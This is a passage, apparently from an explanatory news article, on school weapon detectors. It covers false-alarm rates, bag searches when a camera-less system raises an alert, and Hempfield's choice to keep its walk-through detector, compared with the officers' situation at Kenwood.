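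Even 95% might not have been enough. If it meant wrongly flagging one harmless student in 20, a school of 1,000 students would have about 50 false alarms every morning. The system also works without cameras, so staff couldn't recognise a water bottle from a picture and would have to look in the bag.

Hempfield is keeping the walk-through detector at its entrance. When a detector like that goes off, staff can ask the student to open their bag on the spot. This is also a physical search, and a student with a gun could still react violently. But staff there routinely search bags, so they have much less reason than the officers at Kenwood to assume that the student is armed.
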